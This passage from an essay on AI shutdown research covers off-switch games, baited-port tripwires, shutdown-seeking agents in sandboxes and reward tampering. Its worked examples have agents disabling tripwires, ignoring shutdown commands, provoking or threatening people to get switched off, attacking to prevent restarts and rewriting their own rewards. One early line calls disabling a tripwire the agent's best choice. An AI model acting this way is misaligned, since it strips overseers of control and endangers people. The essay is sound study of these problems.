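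Developers also place a tripwire based only on what they know at the time. Suppose a disk starts to fail during the run, and the agent could save valuable data by connecting to a backup server. Even after allowing for the general ban, the agent might think there is a 0.6 chance that people would approve. The tripwire fires either way, so the last row of the table applies again. The agent should ask a person if it can reach one. If it can't, and the exit is real, its best choice under the model is to disable the tripwire.

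Most importantly, the message, like a request to stop, matters only to an agent that wants what people want. For the misaligned agent in the port example, finding a trap raises *p* but leaves the value of a connection at 100, so the trap can deter it only as a threat.

### A robot that is uncertain about the wrong things

The robot in the game may be wrong about what the person wants, but the correct answer is among the possibilities it considers. Carey shows what can happen if a programming error rules it out.

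In the example that Carey also used to test payments for shutdown, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*. Only the person knows *θ*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function mistakenly has a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. The robot is still unsure about *θ*, but it prefers the risky option either way, so nothing the person says about *θ* can change its choice.

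The faulty sign and *θ* = 1 coincide 5% of the time, and the person then loses 50, which lowers their average result by 2.5. They can never get more than 2 in the other cases, so the average is negative whatever instructions they give. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the robot treats the command as more evidence about *θ*.

The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's reward are sound. Milli and colleagues proposed a partial check, in which a robot follows orders for a trial period and then tests whether its model predicts them. Carey objects that such a check doesn't protect against errors it fails to detect. To be reliably correctable, a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Yet people need a shutdown button most when their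 other safeguards have failed, and the robot's beliefs are one of those safeguards.

This argument gives developers a reason to run baited tests even on agents designed to be uncertain about what people want. Carey's faulty robot would take the risky option at the first opportunity unless it suspected a trap, so a well-hidden test could reveal the error before a real opportunity arose.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

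In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) assume that the robot has sound aims and beliefs and that the person is rational, but that the two have different information. They find that the best joint strategy sometimes requires the robot to act without deferring to the person.

In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the person knows which. The assistant obtains some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. Running the code has these values for both of them:

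| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the assistant always asks for permission but can't say which kind of code it has. On version 1.0, the person expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. On version 2.0, they expect (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agree. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

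The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but each refusal now prevents a crash. The average is (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other strategy does as well. A tester who saw the assistant run legacy code without permission might call it disobedient, even though this strategy serves the person best.

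The problem disappears if the assistant can say which kind of code it has, because the person would then allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer.

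Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit. When the person can see the full version number, the best strategy is to ask about only one of the two kinds of code. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person has less control. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it defer less.

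A simple tripwire is an extreme case of a poorly informed overseer, because it detects only that the agent has used the port, which the agent already knows. If the result about redundant information also applies to a tripwire, then even an agent that shares people's goals gains nothing by leaving the decision to it.

Garber and colleagues say people should care about losing control to an assistant that maximizes their payoff, because the payoff function may leave out part of what they want. A strategy that maximizes it can therefore still be bad for them. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

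### Listening without obeying

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth argues more generally that the game's proof needs strong assumptions about how the robot reasons and what it can learn from the person.

Neth adapts an example of Russell's, in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel room. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she approves 90% of the time and a booking she approves is worth 45 on average. But suppose her answer is misleading with probability *e*, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself. Then

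EU(defer) = 0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 − 0.1 × *e* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*e*

Rob now books without asking if the error rate *e* is above about 1.2%. The earlier robot tolerated an error rate of 40% because it was much less confident. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a robot confident enough not to defer.

This is consistent with a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which states that under certain conditions free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff. When Rob defers, it receives information but also gives up the option of booking after Alice says no. If *e* is 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7, while hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. A robot could therefore treat every shutdown command as useful evidence and still carry on.

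An agent that can examine a port's wiring without losing anything learns whether the port has a trap and can then decide what to do about it. For an agent that wants what people want, this is at least as good as leaving the outcome to the trigger. A log that shows an agent probing a trap is therefore weak evidence that the agent has bad aims.

Some agents might not want the information a person could give them. Good's theorem assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that agents designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes refuse free information, because it might mislead them. An agent that isn't sure it will update correctly can also have reason to refuse. Any real agent should have some doubt about its updating, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

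Neth accepts that Rob is acting sensibly if its initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. If deference depends on the robot's initial beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth also thinks failures to defer are likely in practice, since people often send misleading signals, and a single failure could be irreversible.

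The argument means uncertainty can't guarantee that Rob defers, but it could still help. When *e* is 2%, Rob would lose only about 0.3 out of 40 by deferring, so a small reward for obedience would be enough here, although Carey's objections to fixed rewards still apply.

### Giving shutdown instructions priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines uncertainty with a separate rule for shutdown. In its version of the game, the person reveals some preferences, and the robot learns from them before deciding whether to defer. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot never has a reason to avoid supervision. If the person sometimes errs, the robot defers only if it represents its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations with error-prone people, a robot that used a single best estimate of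 their preferences never deferred.

Forcing people to choose can make them look more error-prone than they are. Someone who can't rank two options, because each is better in a different way, may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot without uncertainty would take this for error and avoid supervision, so Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that two options are incomparable. (Thornley's proposal puts gaps in the agent's preferences. These gaps are in the preferences of the people it serves.)

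For shutdown, they describe each outcome by whether the robot shuts down and how well the task goes. They want a robot that never blocks a shutdown when told to stop, never causes one when told to continue, and ranks tasks independently of how it ranks shutdown and continuing. They prove that a robot can meet all these requirements only if the value of shutting down depends on the instruction.

A robot could get this wrong if it learned from data that omitted the instructions. If the people in the data usually preferred shutdown, it would learn to value shutdown in general and try to cause it. If they usually preferred to let the robot run, it would try to prevent shutdown.

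The designers could build in a bonus for following the instruction, but a finite bonus may be too small. Suppose the robot could complete more tasks by blocking a shutdown, and each task is worth 10. A bonus of 50 would outweigh four more tasks but not six. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of tasks, but every outcome in which the robot obeyed would then have the same infinite value, so the robot would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

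Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a lexicographic ordering, in which the robot first compares outcomes by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no amount of task value can outweigh disobedience. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of utilities to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber's game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this approach as lexicographic too, and notes that it doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about people's preferences.

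Strict priorities can have absurd results when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues observe that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, since any trip could end in a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects. They leave open how to implement strict priorities, and concede that differences between the robot's and the person's beliefs about the world undermine their guarantees.

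Their proof covers instructions from a person, and extending it to a baited port reveals a problem. Until someone tells the robot to stop, it ranks staying on above any improvement in its work. If this ranking is extended to probabilities in the natural way, the robot will avoid a port with even a 1% chance of being bait, however much it values a connection, so passing the test would reveal nothing about its interest in the network. The robot would also give up any amount of useful work to disconnect a tripwire that might fire without an instruction. Designers could define the firing of the tripwire as an instruction to stop, which the robot would then obey. But the model takes the instruction as given, so it doesn't determine whether the robot would try to keep the tripwire from firing.

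## Can a test be built around an agent that wants to be shut down?

Even an agent that obeys every instruction to stop may have a reason to disarm a tripwire. An agent that wanted shutdown more than anything else would keep the shutdown mechanism working and try to reach it as fast as possible. To test such an agent, developers would put a shutdown button behind a barrier and use shutdown as the bait.

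### Changing the sign of the reward

The idea has a mathematical basis. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run AIXI itself. At each step AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward. The probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as its estimate of the probability that it will die. If it gives 0.5 to one observation and 0.3 to the only other, the remaining 0.2 is its estimate of the chance that it receives no observation and never acts again.

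"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that a reward-maximizing agent treats death exactly like a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever. Nobody has to program this value, because steps that never happen add nothing to the total reward.

Whether 0 is attractive depends on the alternative. Suppose each reward counts for 0.9 as much as it would have one step earlier. A reward of *r* at every step is then worth

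*r* + 0.9*r* + 0.81*r* + … = *r* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*r*

If every step gives a reward of −1, continuing to run is worth −10, so the agent shuts itself down at the first opportunity. If designers add 2 to the reward for every step, continuing is worth +10 and the agent avoids shutdown. Martin and colleagues prove this more generally for an agent that knows its environment. The agent seeks certain death if its rewards are all negative, and avoids death if none are negative and it has something to gain by living.

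This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally changes nothing. Adding 5 to every number in the port example didn't change the agent's choices because it raised the value of shutdown too. Here the value of shutdown stays at 0 while every other value changes.

Negative rewards can also make the agent useful. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step it idles and −0.2 for each step of good work. The discounted total is −10 for idling forever and −2 for working forever, so the agent shuts down if it can and otherwise works.

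Martin and colleagues suggest that an agent that wants to be shut down could act as its own tripwire. With an ordinary tripwire, designers have to specify a forbidden condition, which a clever AI may get around. This agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, so nobody would have to define or enforce a condition. They concede that the agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to self-destruct is a serious design problem.

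Another of their results applies to any test that ends the run. An agent never observes its own death, so each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its surroundings are safe, however large the risk really was. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that ports are harmless and that each use carries a 20% chance of shutdown. After surviving ten uses, it puts the probability that ports are harmless at about 0.90. An agent that learns only from its own continuous experience therefore can't learn that an action causes shutdown by taking it and being shut down.

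### Safes, puzzles and sandboxes

The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson turned the idea into a proposal for useful AI. The AI's only final goal would be to shut down, but something in its surroundings would prevent this until it either completed tasks for people or developed a dangerous ability. Developers who fear hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who cracks a cryptographic code. If they fear internet access, they could put the shutdown procedure on a website. They could keep a robot in a locked room with a clearly marked shutdown button outside. To detect disobedience, they could order the AI not to shut down.

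They think this goal is much easier to define than something like human flourishing. For example, shutdown could mean that the AI's use of computing power falls below a threshold. Trainers could reward every press of a button, and the same goal would suit an AI doing any kind of work. The goal also has a natural end, because an AI that has shut down can't keep checking whether it succeeded. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips, by contrast, can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them and making spares.

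Eric Zhang proposed a similar scheme in a 2023 forum post, *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, named after a cartoon character whose ultimate goal is to stop existing. Zhang's AI can shut itself down by solving a "tripwire problem". A hard general problem would cap the AI's overall ability. An easy problem just outside its assigned subject would show that it had started thinking about other subjects. A third kind would be visible only to an AI that understood its own situation. Zhang would rather make the problems too easy than too hard, since people can turn the AI back on, though they should think carefully first. But there may be no suitable problem, because any problem that a useful AI can't solve might be so hard that an AI able to solve it is already out of control.

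Conitzer suggests two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner one, which is just strong enough that an escape would begin to worry the developers. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button is outside the inner sandbox. The outer sandbox is as hard and slow to escape from as the developers can make it. The AI communicates with people through a narrow channel, such as text messages. Its primary goal is to shut down with the button, and its secondary goal is to be helpful if it can't.

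The inner sandbox needs a way out for every ability that would worry the developers. They could set up a public website, tell the AI about it, and have a single visit open the sandbox or end the run. If they fear manipulation, they could add puzzles about what other people think and want, since solving these should be easier than manipulating someone.

The website resembles Bostrom's fake port, but the agent's incentive is reversed. Suppose shutdown is worth 50 to the agent, and carrying on with its task is worth 10 with or without a connection. Then

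EU(use the port) = *p* × 50 + (1 − *p*) × 10 = 10 + 40*p*

The agent uses the port whenever *p* is above 0, and the more confident it is that the port is a trap, the more it wants to use it. Announcing the trap therefore makes it work better, unlike Bostrom's trap, which deters the agents it was supposed to catch if they are told about it.

### Conitzer's theorem

Conitzer also asks what would have to be true for the scheme to guarantee safety. The argument describes each AI by a list of scores, one for each ability. For every dangerous set of scores, it assumes that there is a set of strictly lower scores with these properties:

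- Any AI with at least the lower scores can get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers will at some point try an AI between the two levels, and will finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one.
- That AI will immediately get out and press the button.
- People will then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

If all this is true, nobody ever creates a dangerous AI. Developers would first have tried a weaker AI that could get out. It would have got out and pressed the button, and people would have stopped before creating the dangerous one.

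Suppose AIs are scored from 0 to 10 on hacking and persuasion. An AI with 8 for hacking and 6 for persuasion is dangerous, and 4 and 2 are enough to get out of the sandbox. Developers test an AI with 6 and 4, it presses the button, and they stop. If they had gone straight from an AI with 3 and 1 to one with 8 and 6, they would have had no warning. The theorem also explains why the sandbox needs several exits. If an AI with 9 for hacking and 1 for persuasion is dangerous, a weaker AI with almost no skill at persuasion must be able to get out by hacking alone.

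Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and uses the theorem to show how much has to go right. Most of the practical worries about shutdown-seeking agents threaten one of them:

| Assumption | Worries that threaten it |
|---|---|
| The sandbox has an exit for every dangerous ability | Unforeseen abilities; manipulation through the text channel |
| Developers test an AI in between | A sudden jump in ability |
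| The AI gets out and presses the button at once | Threats, harm on the way, fear of a restart, copies, caring about the button, helping similar agents |
| People then stop | A stronger barrier after each shutdown; dependence on the AI |

Time wasted on escape attempts threatens none of the four, but it could discourage developers from using the scheme at all.

### Getting people to press the button

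Soares and colleagues raised the best-known objection before any of these designs appeared. An agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach the button may deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it. A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's forum draft adds that the danger grows as the agent's job gets harder, because failing catastrophically may be far easier than succeeding.

Suppose developers promise to shut the agent down when it finishes its job, and the agent values shutdown at 50 and continuing to run at 10. The agent can also provoke an immediate shutdown by causing harm. This always works, but the effort involved lowers the value of this option by 5, to 45. An easy job with a 95% chance of success is worth 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 10 = 48, so the agent does the job. A hard job with a 30% chance of success is worth only 22, so the agent causes harm.

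In their draft, Goldstein and Robinson replied that if the AI manipulates people successfully, it merely shuts down, and people can start again with another one. This overlooks the harm the AI does to persuade them. The fuller answer in the published version distinguishes two worries, that manipulation will hurt people and that people will have to shut the AI down too often for it to be useful, and treats both as signs of a badly designed environment. If an AI meant to draw cute animals draws disturbing pictures to get turned off, developers can adjust the next version so that misbehaving is less rewarding than doing the job.

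One adjustment is a "slow shutdown", in which developers cut the AI's computing power until it is almost off and has too little left to manipulate anyone or hurry the shutdown. Suppose a slow shutdown is worth 25 to the agent and provoking one is worth 20, so the agent prefers even the hard job to provoking one. If the job had only a 20% chance of success, it would be worth 18, less than provoking a shutdown, and the agent would misbehave again. To deter misbehavior however hopeless the job is, a slow shutdown must be worth less than 15. But if it is worth less than 10, the agent would rather keep running and has a reason to resist it. Developers would have to set the value between 10 and 15 without being able to see the agent's values, which is much the same problem as with a fixed payment for shutdown.

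The draft also suggests giving the AI a "happy" shutdown that it wants and a "sad" one to threaten it with. This idea has the same weakness, because the AI would have an ordinary motive to disable the button for the sad one.

Another commenter doubted that threats were a special problem for an AI that wants to be shut down, since any AI whose success depends on people might threaten them. The first commenter replied by comparing two AIs that threaten to blow up a building, one demanding $100 for a staple factory and the other demanding to be shut down. People's natural response is to switch the AI off. This defeats the first AI's purpose, so it has some reason not to make the threat, but it gives the second what it wants. The second AI's offer is also easier to trust, because shutting it down should stop the harm. It may also have reason to cause harm at once instead of threatening it.

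The doubter suggested that people commit to shutting down any AI that makes a plausible threat. They would lose that AI's work but have a strong incentive to build better AIs. This seems sensible during development, but it would not protect anyone from an AI that harms people without warning.

Goldstein and Robinson say that critics would have to show that no effective environment is possible, which they doubt anyone can easily do. That seems a generous standard for a safety measure. Conitzer answers that if the AI can manipulate people before it can get out, the inner sandbox needs an easier exit. But an agent may not need much skill to provoke people, since any agent with access to a company's files can delete them. Escaping the inner sandbox therefore has to be easier than doing something alarming, which is plausible in a sealed test but much less so when the agent has real responsibilities.

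Attempts to bring about shutdown are not always bad. Thorstad leaves the usual ban on causing shutdown requests out of the definition of the shutdown problem, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. A shutdown-seeking agent that pointed out its own real faults would be helpful, but it would also have a reason to invent faults.

Goldstein and Robinson also consider using shutdown-seeking agents only during development. Once developers trusted their methods, they could build agents with other goals for customers, who would not have to deal with agents trying to get shut down. However, the released agents would no longer work as tripwires.

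### Harm on the way out, restarts and copies

An agent that wants to be shut down may cause damage without trying to influence anybody. Conitzer worries that it might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first change the world to make its plan more likely to work. Developers can tell the agent to shut down quickly and gracefully, and can penalize large side effects. The simple button also helps, because an agent that can press it has little reason to look for a more elaborate way to shut down.

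Defining a graceful shutdown is hard. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it has begun constructing a building. Stopping its heavy machines at once might endanger people nearby, while taking down what it has built might require parts of the agent to stay active for days. Goldstein and Robinson's threshold for computing power makes it clear whether an agent has shut down on one machine, but the agent could meet that threshold by moving its work to another machine.

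Several commenters feared that an agent would kill or disable everyone who might turn it back on. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an AI that attacks people first may fail and lose its chance, so simply trying to shut down is more reliable. How good this reply is depends on what the developers will do next. Suppose permanent shutdown is worth 50, and a restart leaves the agent with 10, as if it had never stopped. If *r* is the probability of a restart,

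EU(press the button) = (1 − *r*) × 50 + *r* × 10 = 50 − 40*r*

Suppose the agent could instead try to make a restart impossible before it shuts down. This succeeds with probability *q*, and otherwise the agent is stuck running:

EU(prevent a restart first) = *q* × 50 + (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10 + 40*q*

The agent attacks first when *q* is greater than 1 − *r*, that is, when its attack is more likely to succeed than the developers are to leave it off. It needs a more than 95% chance of success if they restart 5% of agents, but only a more than 20% chance if they restart 80%. Developers who routinely restart their agents therefore make the button less attractive than an attack.

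An agent that wanted only a temporary shutdown wouldn't mind a restart. But Goldstein and Robinson note that it might first set up defenses to stop anyone from permanently disabling it while it was off, especially if it had other work to get back to. Training might also accidentally produce an agent that wants as many shutdowns as possible. A commenter imagined one that seized both switches and turned itself off and on forever.

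It's also unclear what counts as the agent. In a comment on the draft, the writer Gwern asks what shutdown would mean for a swarm of programs that call the same language model. It could mean ending one calculation, stopping the program that coordinates the swarm, or erasing every copy of the model, perhaps including copies that somebody retrained. If the agent's idea of itself is too narrow, it may shut down and leave capable copies running. Goldstein and Robinson warn that if it is too broad, the agent might try to destroy the world to be sure of erasing every copy.

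Goldstein replied that for an agent that stores its experiences as text, shutdown could mean adding nothing more to this memory. Gwern objected that the agent could keep an identical file elsewhere. Goldstein also expects an AI with human-level intelligence to have some concept of itself that developers could use. That may be right, but the developers would still have to check that its concept matched theirs.

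An agent might also build successors that don't want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that it would face the same risks as human developers when it built another AI, and would probably give it the same safe goal. Gwern replies that an agent that cares only about its own shutdown has no reason to care what its successors do afterwards. Another commenter imagines developers who promise an AI shutdown if it builds them a research assistant. The AI builds one that wants to escape, but keeps it under control until the developers have checked it. When the developers then shut down the AI as promised, they remove the only effective guard on the assistant.

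Gwern adds that versions of the agent without the shutdown goal will tend to spread because they keep running, and that people will also try to remove an annoying safety mechanism. Ofria put similar selection pressure on his simulated organisms when he deleted the fast replicators. Repeated copying and retraining could gradually remove the desire to press the button.

### Will the agent want the right thing?

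Rewarding an agent for pressing a shutdown button may teach it to care about pressing the button rather than shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson point out that such an agent would have a reason to disconnect the button, so that it could press it and stay on. Conitzer adds that the agent might gather resources to press the button many times, to be sure. But an agent that wants to be shut down by any means might choose a disastrous one. Conitzer suggests a combined goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

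Rewarding progress toward the button causes a different problem. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study agents that are rewarded for steps toward what people want as if people wanted those steps for their own sake. In an earlier experiment, an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder to get a key. Its learned reward function also rewarded it for reaching the top rung, so it stayed there indefinitely. If people want an agent to shut down and it is also rewarded for getting closer to shutdown, it may keep running to collect that reward.

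Suppose shutdown brings a single reward of 50, and standing beside the open safe brings 1 per step. With the discount of 0.9 used earlier, standing there forever is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. A more patient agent, with a discount of 0.99, values standing there at 100 and stays. The negative rewards of Martin and colleagues avoid this problem, and Goldstein and Robinson mention them as a possible remedy for agents that care about the button itself. If standing beside the safe brings −0.5 per step and shutdown brings 0, the agent gains nothing by waiting, however patient it is. Designers would have to make sure that no repeatable reward rose above zero.

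It's uncertain whether the goal of being shut down would survive outside training. Gwern expects a general-purpose model trained on a simple map with a shutdown button to learn only that the button is worth pressing on that map. Goldstein answers that developers can give some agents built on language models their goal in plain English. But Conitzer warns that if earlier training taught such a model to complete every objective, it might delay shutdown until it had finished its secondary task, perhaps making major changes to the world first.

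Wanting to be shut down might also encourage an agent to develop the abilities that developers fear. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that the effect is large, since those abilities help with most goals anyway. They also suggest a conditional goal, "shut down if you can", which an agent can satisfy either by shutting down or by never becoming able to. An agent with this goal has no reason to learn hacking just to open the safe, but it is difficult to find a reward function that teaches the agent the condition.

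### Agents that reason about other agents

Even an agent with exactly the intended goal might not press the button at once. Conitzer imagines one that suspects many similar AIs are in the same position. Under causal decision theory, it should consider only the effects of its act, but under evidential decision theory it should also treat its act as evidence about what similar agents do, so it may have a reason to help them shut down before it presses the button.

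Suppose two similar agents each have a 60% chance of shutting down alone. Help from the other would raise this to 90%, but giving help lowers the helper's own chance by 10 percentage points. Whatever one agent does, there is a 90% chance that the other does the same. An agent using the evidential theory expects to shut down with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 if it helps and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63 if it doesn't, so it helps. An agent using the causal theory doesn't help, because helping lowers its own chance and can't cause the other agent to help. Conitzer says an agent may also help if it uses functional decision theory, in which it chooses as if it were setting the output of a procedure that similar agents share.

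Developers could specify shutdown "without outside help from other AIs". This might remove the motive, but they might well not think of it until an agent had already spent its last minutes interfering with other systems.

Related reasoning could lead an agent to reject the bargain of work in exchange for shutdown. A commenter on Zhang's post regards the bargain as a threat, since developers create an agent that wants not to exist and then withhold shutdown until it does the work. If people knew that an agent would never give in to this threat, they would have no reason to create it, and the agent would prefer not to be created. It might therefore refuse to work even after they had created it.

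Zhang replied that the agent should want to do the task for its own sake, just less than it wants to shut down, and might also place some value on having existed. If it refused to work and shut itself down instead, the tripwire would have worked as intended. The commenter objected that each fix requires developers to have more control over the agent's goals. If they had that much control, they could give it the goal of doing the task safely.

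Probably the most serious criticism of the scheme as a way to get useful work out of an AI is that wanting shutdown may not be substantially easier to teach than other goals, as its supporters need it to be. Zhang thinks it is, because an agent can come to want shutdown by accident, and because the goal is far simpler than everything people care about. But an AI doesn't have to be taught everything people care about to do one job safely, and teaching it to want shutdown is much closer in difficulty to that more modest aim.

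Some readers also objected that if the agent can have experiences, creating it with a wish not to exist might be like creating something that suffers constantly. Zhang thought this impression came mostly from comparing the agent with suicidal people, but added the concern to the post.

### Wasted effort and dependence

A shutdown-seeking agent may spend all its time trying to get past the barrier to shutdown instead of doing its job. Conitzer thinks developers can arrange things so that it soon makes sense for the agent to give up. Exits that an agent either finds right away or never finds would help.

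Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it can solve a puzzle and, if it can, that each hour of work has a 90% chance of success. Solving the puzzle triggers shutdown, which is worth 50 to the agent. Its task is worth 10, and each hour spent on the puzzle lowers that value by 1. Another hour is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 2.4%. The chance is 45% in the first hour, about 8% in the second if the first fails, and under 1% in the third if both fail. The agent therefore gives up after two failed hours and does its task.

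Quick exits also reduce the danger of dependence. In another of Conitzer's scenarios, a powerful AI fails to get out for a long time, people come to rely on it completely, and then one day it succeeds and shuts down. People might go back to an earlier version, but if a widely publicized discovery helped the AI get out, earlier versions might be able to use it too. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article that covers Conitzer's proposal, points out that another scheme, giving shutdown instructions strict priority, works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope with the AI stopping. Conitzer's proposal has the same requirement, and under it the agent chooses when to stop.

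### Raising the barrier after each shutdown

The theorem's last assumption depends entirely on people. An agent that presses the button stops working, so its developers lose a product. Conitzer worries that they will try to get it back in the obvious way, by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, perhaps while competing over who will accept the most risk. If they do this often enough, the inner sandbox will hold an agent that can already do dangerous things through the text channel or with human help.

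Goldstein and Robinson count the chance to try again as an advantage, since developers can learn from each failure how to build a better environment. Both views can be right, depending on how the agent got out. If it solved a badly written puzzle that any chess program could solve, replacing the puzzle makes the test better. But if it broke strong encryption, a longer key would only postpone the next warning. Conitzer would restart only after studying what happened and finding reason to be confident, and notes that even careful developers may eventually meet a dangerous ability they didn't anticipate.

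Conitzer also asks whether adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures could at least do no harm. It might do harm if people accidentally released an AI stronger than they intended and it turned out to be wonderful. Conitzer rules this case out by assuming that people want an AI to shut down if its abilities make them uncomfortable. Manipulation seems a more worrying exception, because the added goal could give a reason to threaten people to an agent that had a harmless job, no interest in its off-switch and no such reason before.

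### What pressing the button reveals

If an agent gets through a well-designed barrier and presses the shutdown button, it has the ability the barrier was built to detect, and it preferred shutdown to its other options at that moment. Its developers gave it that preference, so pressing the button isn't evidence of good aims. An agent that would have threatened people if the barrier had been harder to get through would press the button just as readily. The developers also don't learn how the agent would have pursued its secondary goal, because it shut down before it needed to pursue that goal.

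An agent that doesn't press the button may be too weak to reach it, or may not want to. Suppose 200 of 1,000 agents can get out, and training has given 90% of agents the goal of shutting down, whether or not they can get out. Then 180 press the button. Of the 820 that don't, 20 can get out, or about 2.4%, compared with 20% at the start. If training succeeds only half the time, 100 of the 900 agents that don't press the button can get out, or about 11%. Developers most need to find the agents that can get out but don't press the button, since they have the dangerous ability and want something other than shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the scheme does little about a dangerous agent that imitates a safe one until its release, or about an agent whose goals change later.

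Developers can separately check whether the agent wants to be shut down by first giving it a shutdown button with no barrier. If it doesn't press that button, they can't infer anything about its abilities from its leaving the guarded one alone. But an agent with other aims might press the unguarded button to make its training look successful, particularly if it expected to be restarted.

The commenter who saw the bargain as a threat thought the idea might work better as a "fire alarm". Developers would train a series of stronger and stronger agents that had no job and wanted only to shut down. When one escaped and pressed the button, the developers would stop there until they knew how to make agents of that strength safe. The commenter doubted that even this would work, but Zhang agreed that it needed fewer assumptions. An agent with no job has no bargain to refuse, and nobody comes to depend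 on it. Developers could also apply the result to ordinary agents built from the same model, which could probably get through the same barrier even though they don't want to press the button.

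## Would the agent tamper with the test itself?

An agent that wants to shut down has a reason to keep its shutdown button working, but one that wants the connection behind the forbidden port would rather have the connection and keep running. If that agent can reach the shutdown trigger, it may disable it before using the port.

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries to maximize a numerical reward and may find it easier to interfere with the scoring than to do its job. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent could alter the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a score. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent might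 use it to set its own score. The agent could also tamper with the feedback that people use to correct the function, for instance by replacing the manufacturer's update with its own. Or it could falsify the function's inputs, as when a self-driving car uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, then stops driving. An agent that exploits a badly written scoring rule isn't tampering in this sense, because the scoring process still works as its designers built it.

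Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes objects around a small map. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the function. On other squares, the agent can change the reward for each object itself. An agent that simply maximizes the reward it will receive sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything.

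### Which parts of the test matter to the agent

Everitt and colleagues find such incentives by drawing causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for other facts, and diamonds for what the agent is trying to maximize. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

An agent has an instrumental goal of causing an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. In the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward node (a diamond). If the diagram is right and has no such path, the agent has no such goal. A path shows only that the agent could have the goal, since the effect might be zero.

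In the port example, the main paths are:

- act → connection → utility
- act → trigger → shutdown → utility
- act → record of the test → developers' decision → release → utility

Another circle represents whether the port is bait. Arrows run from it to the connection and the shutdown, but no arrow runs from the act to it, because the developers made that choice before the run.

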